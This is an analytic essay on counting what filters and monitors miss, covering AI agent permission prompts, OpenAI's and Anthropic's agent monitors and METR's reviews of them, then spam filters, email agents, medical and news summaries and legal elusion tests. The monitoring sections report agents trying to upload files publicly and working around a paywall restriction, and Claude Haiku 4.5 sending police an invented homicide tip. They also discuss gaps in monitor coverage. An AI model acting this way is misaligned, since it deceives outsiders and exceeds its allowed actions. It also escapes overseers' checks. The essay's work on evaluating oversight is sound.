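Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Users who reject 3% of harmless prompts and every dangerous one would approve 96.9% of all prompts. If they missed every dangerous prompt, they would approve 97.0%. Ordinary variation in the work would hide the difference of 0.1 percentage points between catching every dangerous prompt and catching none.

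On the same assumption, people would reject about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, and at most one of those 30 would be dangerous. People would reject the rest for other reasons, such as when a command would work but isn't how the user wants the job done. So a rising rejection rate wouldn't show that people were catching more danger either.

Users are much more critical of plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a task, and reject 39% of them. This shows that many users are willing to say no, and fits the idea that they pay less attention to permission prompts. But plans also give users more to object to. A safe plan can still take too long, leave something out or solve the wrong problem, while users have hardly any reason to refuse a command to list the files in a folder.

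The experiment with paid testers is much better evidence of inattention, because every approval of a planted command was a mistake. To learn the same thing from ordinary use, a company would need to know which prompts were dangerous. If it doesn't know, it could look at how quickly people answer, since someone who approves a 20-line command in half a second can't have read it, whether or not the command is dangerous.

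Users' settings show more clearly that people don't want to be asked for permission. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which is much the same because those programs can run almost any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had turned off permission prompts at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

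A user who allows every Python program has set the threshold for flagging so high that Claude can run harmful code unflagged. This can be reasonable if the agent works on a disposable computer with no passwords or customer data, because the user may lose very little if something goes wrong. But people grant these permissions to stop interruptions, and the permissions may stay in force after people move to riskier work. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions so that the classifier still checks the commands they cover.

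Anthropic earlier put the approval rate at 93%, and the share of prompts that users reject has more than halved since then. If users exempt routine commands, the approval rate should instead fall, because the remaining prompts should on average be less routine. Users may increasingly be approving prompts out of habit, or Claude may have become better at proposing commands that people want.

### Harm in the sessions Anthropic reviewed

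The best production data compare manual sessions with auto mode sessions. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model rated the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity rating of 7 meant harm to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database.

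At that severity or above, Anthropic found harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every severity level tested. These figures matter more to the user than the approval rate because they measure what the agent did.

They are shares of flagged sessions, however, and not of all sessions. If auto mode sessions were more likely to be flagged for harmless reasons, their share would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. In this invented example, harm is equally common in both modes:

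| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Flagging could differ this much between the two modes. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives a safety system more to flag, and they may contain alarming commands that the classifier blocked before they did any harm. But longer sessions also give an agent more opportunities to do damage, so if the rate of harm per session were the same in both modes, the rate per action would be lower in auto mode. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the number of sessions in each mode and how many its systems flagged.

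Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic recommends reviewing Claude's actions manually when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed this advice, manual sessions would include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Randomly assigning users to a mode would remove this problem.

Many of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run without a person approving them, because nearly half of users exempted some shell commands from prompts. If so, the 6.3% partly reflects actions nobody checked. That is a good argument for auto mode over blanket permissions, but it doesn't show that people who read their prompts do worse than the classifier.

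The rating model may also be biased toward auto mode. The classifier's typical mistake is to treat a user as having agreed to something when they haven't. The rating model judged the same question from the same sessions, and if it made the same mistake, it would have recorded the harm as something the user requested. People could check this by rating a sample of the sessions without knowing which mode was used.

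Despite these doubts, the comparison still points in the same direction as the experiment with paid testers, so it is reasonable to conclude that auto mode is safer than the way many people use permission prompts. However, the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are poor estimates of how much safer it is.

### OpenAI's monitor and the problem of agreement

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read each agent's whole record, including its reasoning, and looked for signs that the agent was pursuing something its user did not want. The most serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The behaviour it caught included attempts to upload files to the public internet.

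Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. If there were 20 million records, that is one alert per 20,000 records. A small team could properly investigate the resulting seven or so alerts a day. Most of the hospitals and security teams described earlier have longer queues.

A short queue can mean that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses a lot. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as problems they hadn't reported. This check is useful because a single missed report would have exposed a weakness, but it doesn't give a miss rate.

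The obvious cases that employees notice and report are probably also the easiest for the monitor to catch. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, 30 obviously and 70 subtly. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases. The monitor catches all 30 obvious cases and 20 of the subtle ones. It has then flagged everything that employees reported and 40 cases that they didn't, which looks excellent, but it has missed half of the misbehavior.

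If the monitor's mistakes had nothing to do with what employees notice, their reports would be a random sample of the misbehaviour, and the monitor's agreement with them would be informative. Even then, a monitor that matched all of 50 reports could have a true miss rate of almost 6%, because the sample is small. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts has the same limitation, since it can be checked against only four known incidents. A search with a 50% chance of catching each such incident would find all four about one time in 16.

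Reviewers could look for misses by reading a random sample of unflagged records instead of relying on what employees notice. But if the monitor missed as many cases as it flagged, they would have to read about 20,000 records to find each miss.

A monitor also misses any misbehavior in traffic it never receives. OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. At that rate, 20,000 of every 20 million records would go unmonitored. If agents in unusual set-ups misbehave more often, the unmonitored 0.1% of traffic would contain more than 0.1% of the misbehavior.

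Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, when internal agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, only 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring. This is compatible with the 99.9% OpenAI gave seven months earlier, because that figure covered only coding agents. If the monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it receives, and misbehaviour is equally common in the rest, it would catch 68% to 85% of the misbehaviour overall. Lowering its threshold can't catch cases in the remaining 6% to 25% of traffic, because the monitor doesn't receive it.

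### METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring

METR also assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the claim was right. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

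Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who rely on the examples a company chose to publish cannot tell how typical those examples are.

METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR did not test the monitors or search the transcripts, so the review offers an informed opinion but no miss rate. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. Because the published review still contains criticism, it is hard to believe that Anthropic used this power to protect its reputation here, but under the same terms other reviews might not be published.

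### A false tip to the police

One miss became public in October 2026. In an automated test on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description.

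Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. That was 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny gives the delay as two months. How much of that time went to detection and how much to investigation or reporting is not public. A better monitor could shorten only the time spent on detection.

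The tip did little harm because another filter, on the police website, marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. That was the right result in this case, but it meant no detective read the tip and asked who had sent it. If the filter had let it through, detectives could have spent 81 days looking for a person who did not exist.

The test instructions may explain why nothing stopped Claude. They barred it from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that checked Claude's actions against this list might have found nothing wrong. A person asked whether a machine should send invented evidence to a murder inquiry would easily have said no, but someone had to think to ask before the test.

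Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms and working around a restriction to reach data that required payment. It describes the real-world impact of the cases identified so far as minimal. That may well be true, but it can't cover cases that nobody has found, and a case can have serious consequences for an outsider without looking serious in a transcript.

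Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Confirming this will take more cases than are now known. Gao's formula also applies to misses. To show that a monitor misses no more than 5% of such actions, Anthropic would need to test it on at least 59 independent examples, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

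## Tests of email sorting, alert summaries and news digests

Long before anyone had AI agents to monitor, researchers working on spam filters had to decide how bad it is to lose a real message. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested a filter that estimates from a message's words how likely it is to be spam. They mixed 481 spam messages with 2,412 genuine ones from a mailing list for linguists. For the reader, a blocked genuine message is a miss and spam that gets through is a false alarm, so the weight they gave to a lost message is a cost ratio. They tried three ratios, each for a different way of handling blocked mail:

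| What the filter does with blocked mail | Cost ratio | Blocks a message if the chance of spam is above |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | 999 | 99.9% |
| Returns it and asks the sender to resend it to a private address | 9 | 90% |
| The same, but the sender's trouble doesn't count | 1 | 50% |

The lost message is equally important in all three rows, but the ratio falls from 999 to 9 because the sender can still get the message through. The harm from a miss therefore depends heavily on what happens after the filter's decision. The figure of 999 comes from a 99.9% threshold that an earlier team had used, not from a measurement. Androutsopoulos and colleagues thought it reasonable because most users would find losing a genuine message unacceptable.

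To score the filter, they divided the cost of having no filter by the cost of using one. A score below 1 means that people would be better off without it. With a ratio of 999, the simplest version let through 126 of the 481 spam messages and blocked two genuine ones, so its score was

481 / (2 × 999 + 126) = 0.23.

This version lost fewer than one genuine message in 1,000 but did about four times as much harm as having no filter. With a ratio of 9, it again blocked two genuine messages, let through 111 spam messages and scored 3.73.

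Another version, which reduced words to their base forms, lost no genuine mail and scored 2.86 at a ratio of 999. But it did so only with one particular number of words and all of the training data. The researchers concluded that the filter was unsafe if it deleted what it blocked, and their test was also too small to show that it was safe. That version stopped about 306 spam messages, which at 999 to 1 count for less than a third of one genuine message. To be worth using, it would have to lose fewer than one genuine message in about 7,900. Confirming this with the formula Gao used for false alarms would take roughly 23,600 genuine messages with none lost.

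Filters did worse on personal mail, which is more varied than mail from a linguistics list. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, three versions of the same kind of filter scored between 0.11 and 0.15 at a ratio of 999, and a set of keyword rules scored 0.04.

### Personal thresholds in Gmail's Priority Inbox

Ten years later, Google applied similar methods to the harder problem of ranking genuine mail. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, 2010) describes a system that learned what mattered to users without asking them. It treated a message as important if the user acted on it within a set period, for example by opening or answering it. It predicted the probability of such an action from a model of all users and a smaller model of how each person differed from the rest.

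Aberdeen and colleagues found that users disagreed about how bad a miss was compared with a false alarm, something the team had not seen with spam. Users also varied greatly in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and Google could not infer this preference from their behaviour. It therefore gave each user a separate threshold and moved it whenever the user corrected several labels in the same direction.

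The general model was wrong on 45% of 160,000 messages that users had labelled by hand. Adding personal models reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. Users mostly label a message by hand when the software has got it wrong, so these error rates are much higher than for ordinary mail. Even so, the comparison suggests that personal thresholds helped about as much as personal models.

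Priority Inbox was about 80% accurate overall, and its miss rate was three to four times its false-alarm rate. If half of all mail counted as important, it would have missed 30–32% of the important messages and wrongly marked 8–10% of the rest as important. Aberdeen and colleagues point out that people open a lot of mail they agree is unimportant, which means many of these misses were not really mistakes.

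Missed messages are harder to detect. If a user trusted a low ranking and never opened an important message, the system would record its mistake as a correct decision. Accuracy was two or three percentage points higher among active users of Priority Inbox, which Aberdeen and colleagues attribute to the display's influence on users' behavior.

Google also measured time saved. About 2,000 of its employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. Takacsi-Nagy (2010), in *A Priority Inbox update*, reported that typical users spent 15% less time reading mail than Gmail users who hadn't adopted the feature. Neither figure measures whether people missed important messages, since missing a message also reduces reading time.

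### Inboxes and email agents in late 2026

Gmail's AI Inbox combines ranking with summaries. Information Age's *Get ready for Gmail's AI Inbox* describes early footage in which the AI Inbox showed no individual emails, only bullet points listing suggested tasks and "topics to catch up on". The ordinary inbox remained one click below it in the menu. Google began offering several of the new Gmail features to business customers in February, according to *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers* (Barnes, 2026).

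AI Inbox prioritizes mail from frequent correspondents and saved contacts, whom Android Authority (2026) calls "VIPs". Priority Inbox used similar clues, and this is a sensible approach for most mail. However, it does not help with a first message from a hospital, a court or a tenant reporting a gas leak. A filter tested mainly on mail from regular correspondents could look very accurate and still do badly on such messages.

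Apple Mail moves messages it classifies as urgent or important to the top of the inbox. Cordial's *The model knows if they wanted it* warns advertisers that emails below a relevance threshold "disappear from the view most subscribers actually use". Cordial sells marketing software, and many people would prefer not to see its customers' emails, but the same threshold applies to emails they want.

Email agents go further, because the user may not open an inbox at all. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* describes an assistant that handles the user's inbox and messages them when something needs attention. The assistant is still a research preview. OpenAI launched its assistants, called dots, in September. On December 2, it announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they were available worldwide to Plus subscribers, and said that they "learn what matters to you". Meta has a competing agent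 called Muse.

Anthropic has acknowledged that Duet can misread urgency and miss things that arrive between its check-ins, according to *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience* (claudenews, 2026). Lowering the alert threshold could help with the first problem but not the second. An agent that checks the inbox once an hour can't give timely warning of a message that needs an answer within ten minutes, however highly it scores the message. *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) advises early users to keep checking Duet's triage.

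People may not keep checking the AI's choices for long. The technology writer M.G. Siegler has three agents, Muse, dots and Duet, each prepare a morning summary of news and email. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes checking the inbox as well at first, then becoming comfortable after a few months with leaving it to the agents. Siegler finds them very good at picking out what matters. Siegler may be right, but would now rarely notice a miss.

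None of these companies appears to publish a miss rate for its email product. Reviews like Siegler's are useful descriptions of what the products are like to use day to day, but they don't count misses, so customers have almost no information for comparing Gmail's miss rate with Duet's.

Siegler's arrangement could provide a rough count of the important emails that both agents miss. Suppose one agent flags 20 important emails in a week, another flags 18, and 15 are on both lists. The second agent found 15 of the first one's 20, or 75%. If the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, the second agent's 18 emails are about 75% of all the important ones, so there are about 24 in total. The two lists together contain 23, so there is probably one that both agents missed. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because two language models reading the same message will often make the same mistake.

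### Omitting, distorting and inventing

A summary can fail even when it flags the right message. For example, an email might say that Tuesday's meeting will move to Thursday if Ana agrees, and that everyone should bring a signed form. A summary might leave out the form, present the move as settled, or give a room number that isn't in the email. In each case the reader knows that the email exists but may see no reason to open it.

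Omissions take the most work to find because the reviewer has to read the whole original and decide what should have been in the summary. A user who did this would no longer need the summary. Inventions are easier to check for, since the reviewer only has to look for the source of each statement in the summary.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues did both checks on 450 medical notes that a language model had written from transcripts of consultations with family doctors (*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, 2025). Two reviewers from a pool of 50 doctors went through each note and its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

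| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

An average note had nine times as many omissions as unsupported statements, and more than three times as many major ones. The percentages differ by only a little more than a factor of two because unsupported statements are measured as a share of the notes, and omissions as a share of the much longer transcripts. The 3.45% figure also understates how much relevant material the model left out, because the transcripts include greetings and small talk that don't belong in a note. If half of the transcript sentences were clinically relevant, the model omitted about 7% of those.

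Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates that clinical notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Compared with those estimates, the model's notes had fewer errors and about as many omissions, although studies differ in what they count as an omission.

The instructions greatly affected the number of errors. Each experiment used 25 consultations. Between two of them, the researchers changed the prompt, among other things asking for more detail and for important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and major unsupported statements fell from 4 to 1. In another experiment, the model first broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from those, which produced 47 major omissions and 25 major unsupported statements. Both kinds of error rose or fell together, so a designer doesn't always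 have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

TORTUS, the company behind the study, used GPT-4, which is old by now, so the error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the difference between the two denominators will matter for any model.

Results differ in other studies on which error is more common. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* tested AI-drafted summaries at a Japanese hospital and found 19 unsupported statements but only one omission. Under the same definition of a major error, ten of the unsupported statements and the omission were major. Medical records may contain less to leave out than a conversation does, or the reviewers may have searched less thoroughly for omissions.

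Few researchers examine how the errors would affect patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such papers, only one of which analysed the risks to patient safety.

### Summaries that someone must act on quickly

Like an alert summary, a handover between doctors is short, and its recipient has to decide quickly about something they haven't seen. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined 31 AI summaries of phone calls about transferring heart-attack patients to another hospital. Reviewers found few outright inaccuracies, apart from things the model had inferred. They more often noted missing details that the receiving team could have used, such as laboratory tests and relevant history. They also praised the summaries for leaving out unimportant parts of the call.

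Some of the distortions could be dangerous. Several times, the summary recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had said it was ready or under consideration. A receiving doctor who believed this might not give the drug. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated AI notes and doctors' notes from 1 to 5. The AI notes scored 4.00 for completeness, compared with 4.16 for the doctors', and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.50. Completeness showed the smallest difference, so omissions may not have been the main reason for the lower safety score. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits and counted omissions separately. Both models were prone to omit relevant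 information, but the average error had low potential for harm.

These studies tested summaries of calls and visits, not of alarms from patient monitors or alerts from security software. Security alerts are harder to summarize because the summary may have to describe an investigation as well as an event. The agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. If an agent wrote "no suspicious activity found" without mentioning that its search might have failed, the statement could be true and still lead an analyst to close the alert for a bad reason. Tests of alert summaries should therefore check whether the summaries mention failed searches and missing data, as well as whether they are accurate.

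### Errors in news summaries

In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of notifications from news apps. The BBC had complained about a summary, shown under its name, that falsely said the man charged with murdering a US insurance executive had shot himself. Apple later brought the summaries back with the warning described earlier. Errors like this can spread because a reader who sees a false alert with the BBC's name on it has little reason to doubt it and may never open the article. A few notorious examples aren't enough to estimate how often the summaries were wrong.

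The most extensive test of AI and news covers answers to questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers.

| Significant problem with | Share of answers |
|---|---|
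| Any of the criteria | 45% |
| Sources | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45% figure includes answers with sourcing problems, which were the most common kind, so it isn't the share of answers that were false. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% or less for each of the other assistants. The questions also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave them another way to fail. The broadcasters who graded the answers know their own stories well but compete with the assistants for readers, so it would help to have people with no stake in the result grade some of the answers.

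The study's closest measure of omissions is its results on context. Copilot had significant problems with context in 23% of its answers, and the other assistants in about 10%. Sweden's public broadcaster, SVT, thought this was because Copilot gave the shortest answers. If so, a notification of one or two lines should omit even more.

An omission can also make a correct number misleading. In answer to one question, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219, which the answer left out, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%.

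These answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed a lot since. They were already improving then. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% in the previous round to 37%. No follow-up study appears to be available yet, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July.

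More people are getting news through AI. A survey by the UK regulator Ofcom found that one in five Britons uses AI to access news (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Across nine countries, an average of 20% of survey respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*).

### Stories that never reach the reader

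In the broadcasters' study, each question set the subject of the answer. A digest also has to choose its subjects, and a test of accuracy doesn't measure how well it chooses. If 40 stories appear overnight and each digest has room for five, two digests could choose entirely different stories and both score 100% for accuracy, even if one left out a flood warning for the reader's town.

Researchers have paid much less attention to this kind of miss, perhaps because hardly anyone complains about it. The BBC noticed Apple's false alert because the alert carried the BBC's name, but if a digest leaves out a BBC story, neither the BBC nor the reader sees an error. A refusal is easier to notice. When Norway's public broadcaster asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest recent stories, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. A reader who got that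 reply would at least know to look elsewhere.

To test the selection, somebody would have to write a list of the stories a particular reader needed, without having seen the digest. Editors and readers would disagree about much of the list, but they should agree more easily about a few items, such as a recall of a medicine the reader takes or a strike on the reader's train line. A test could start with those and report what share of them each digest included. It would also show whether a digest that learns from what people open gradually stops covering subjects they rarely open but occasionally need.

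### Making a miss less costly

Since every filter misses something, designers can also try to reduce the harm from misses, for example by linking each summary to its original. Kagi, a search company whose email service is in public beta, links every highlight to its source email so that people can read the sender's own words. This helps readers who already suspect that something is wrong or missing. It doesn't help with emails that were never highlighted, and many people don't follow links. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Checking can also be slow. The journalists in the broadcasters' study said a single answer could take several hours to work through.

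Another way is to keep low-priority items where the user can see them. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a companion to the paper on cost ratios, considered a filter that marks suspected spam but leaves it in the mailbox. How much this helps depends on how often people look. Suppose a lost message costs 999 if nobody finds it but only 9 if the user finds it in the pile. For a user who finds 90% of lost messages, the average cost is

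0.1 × 999 + 0.9 × 9 = 108.

At that ratio, the simple spam filter that scored 0.23 would score 1.41, making it worth using without any improvement to the filter. If the user finds only half of the lost messages, the score falls to 0.42. The user must find about 83% of them for the filter to be worth using, not counting the time spent searching. Gmail keeps the ordinary inbox alongside AI Inbox, so users can still check it for missed messages. But someone who stops looking, as Siegler did, will gradually lose this protection even if the software doesn't change.

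Users can also write their own rules, such as Kagi's example, "Anything from my kid's school is important." Such a rule doesn't depend on the user's past clicks, so it can protect messages that a learning system would misjudge because they are rare. It will also flag the school's requests for cake-sale volunteers, though the parent may accept that. The software may still misinterpret the rule, and people can't write rules for messages they don't expect, which include some of the worst to miss.

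Kagi lets people turn off individual AI features and any rule, including the built-in ones. Gmail offers less choice. *Gmail's AI Summaries Highlight A Growing Problem With Google's Gemini Expansion* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a user who doesn't want Gemini to read their email has to turn off the smart features across all of Workspace. Someone who distrusts the email summaries but relies on Gemini in spreadsheets may therefore leave the summaries on.

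Unlike the newer designs, the 2000 proposal to return blocked mail lets the sender know about a miss. A law firm whose spam filter blocked a court order might have learned of the order much sooner if the filter had notified the court. The researchers suggested including a riddle, such as asking for the capital of France, to stop spam software from replying. Any language model could answer that now, and automatic replies would also show spammers which addresses are in use. A filter could instead notify only senders whose identity it can verify, such as courts, hospitals and banks, when an urgent message has gone unread for a day.

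## Trials and audits that count what a filter missed

To publish a miss rate, the company behind an email assistant would first have to find the misses, and the usual check, which reviews only the flagged items, doesn't find them. That check can measure precision, but recall calculated from the same items comes out too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors mostly order a confirming test for patients whose first test was positive, so they find few of the first test's misses.

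Suppose setting B from the earlier example runs for 100 days. Of 2,000 items that matter, it flags 1,600 and leaves 400 among about 993,400 discards. Its true recall is 80%, but the measured recall depends on what somebody checks:

| What somebody checks | Important items found among flags | Important items found among discards | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 1,600 | 0 | 100% |
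| Flags, plus complaints about a tenth of the misses | 1,600 | 40 | 97.6% |
| Flags, plus a random 1% of discards | 1,600 | 4 | 99.8% |
| The same, counting each miss found as 100 | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

The last two rows use the same items. The auditor read every flagged item but only one in 100 discarded items, so each miss in the sample stands for 100 misses.

### Sampling the discard pile

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds, which can mean searching millions of emails. Keyword searches or software set most of the emails aside as irrelevant. Lawyers call the documents set aside the null set, and the share of them that is in fact relevant is the elusion. An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample of the null set.

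In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required such a test in a dispute over a drug's price. The defendant objected to the expense but gave no evidence of the cost. The judge observed that lawyers may "rather not know" how much they missed, since the answer can hurt their case and lead to more work.

Suppose a search discards 100,000 documents, and a random sample of 1,000 of them contains 5 relevant ones. The elusion is 0.5%, so the search missed an estimated 500 relevant documents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 160 to 1,160. If the search had found 2,000 relevant documents, its estimated recall would be 80%, but anything from 63% to 92% would be plausible. A sample of 4,000 containing 20 relevant documents would narrow the interval for the number missed to about 310 to 770.

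The sample has to be far larger if only a few misses matter. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten missed documents, a reviewer would have to read about 26,000 of the 100,000. To have the same chance of finding a single decisive email, they would have to read 95,000. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a reviewer reads about 300 documents a day. At that rate, the sample of 1,000 takes less than four days and the search for the single email takes about 317 days.

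Lawyers often choose a sample of about 2,400, which gives a margin of error of two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the field's attachment to 2,399 an "odd fixation". The two-point margin applies to the share of the discards that is relevant, which is often well below 1%. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, point out that the margin of error on recall is several times larger. They write that such a sample may identify a major failure but can't guarantee success.

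Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent case about a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides fought over missing emails. According to the decision on FindLaw, one company's test involved 590,706 documents and a sample of 2,397, two of which were relevant. If the filter had discarded all 590,706, the company missed about 490 relevant documents, with a plausible range of 60 to 1,780.

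A small sample can also make a bad search look perfect. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 that are among the 100,000 it discards, so its recall is 25%. Someone who reads a sample of 100 discards has about a 5% chance of finding nothing relevant and reporting a recall of 100%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to take smaller samples. Requiring them to report a confidence interval removes much of that incentive, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

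An auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where misses are more likely. Suppose that 450 of the 500 missed documents are among the 10,000 discards with the highest scores. Reading 500 from that group and 500 from the other 90,000 would reduce the estimate's error by about 40% compared with a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample would need to be nearly three times as large to match that. But the 500 from the larger group would usually contain no misses, so the auditor would learn little about relevant documents that the software had scored very low.

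### When the reviewer made the mistake

An elusion test can also miss human reviewers' mistakes. In many legal reviews, software ranks the documents, people read the most promising ones, and the software learns from their decisions. If the test samples only unread documents, it can't find a relevant document that a person read and wrongly rejected.

O'Halloran and colleagues compared two kinds of test in a lawsuit over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Barristers searched 169,000 documents for several topics using a leading commercial tool, then sampled the unread documents to estimate recall. An independent reviewer later read a sample from every pile, including documents that the barristers had accepted or rejected, without knowing their decisions. On six topics, the team could compare the results:

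| Topic | Recall from the barristers' elusion test | Recall when an independent reviewer read the same elusion sample | Recall from the blind sample of every pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance reserves | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| Claims handling | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| Underwriting and pricing | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| Audits | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| Dealings with a related company | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| Loans and guarantees | 91% | 40% | 55% |

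The barristers' elusion test gave a higher recall than the blind sample on five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points. O'Halloran and colleagues attribute the gap to reviewers knowing that the unread pile is not supposed to contain anything relevant, and to mistakes in the piles that the test leaves out. They want lawyers to stop using elusion tests. Two members of the team, Grossman and Cormack, built a rival search tool, which did better than the commercial one in the same study. Their involvement is a reason to doubt the ranking of the tools, but less reason to doubt the gap between the tests, since both tests measured the same tool.

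The middle column shows how much the recall estimate depends on one person's judgement. For loans and guarantees, it fell from 91% to 40% when an independent reviewer read the same sample. If that sample had the typical size of 2,395 documents, the original reviewer found about two relevant documents in it and the independent reviewer found about 24.

In June 2026, a study by the law firm Redgrave found that an elusion test and a blind sample of the whole collection gave recall estimates 36 percentage points apart. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a team of 24 people used ranking software to review 45,004 documents from an archive on opioid marketing. Their elusion test, which samples the discarded documents, found none that were relevant, so it put recall at 100%. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without knowing the team's decisions, and found 73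 relevant ones, of which the team had caught 64%. With a sample of 73 relevant documents, the plausible range for recall is about 53% to 74%.

A generative AI tool had reviewed the same collection, and after reading its reasons for disagreeing, the expert reclassified ten documents as relevant. Cameron points out that the AI may have corrected the expert or merely persuaded them, and that there was no second expert to decide which. The researchers also didn't check whether the AI's reasoning would have changed the expert's mind about documents already marked relevant.

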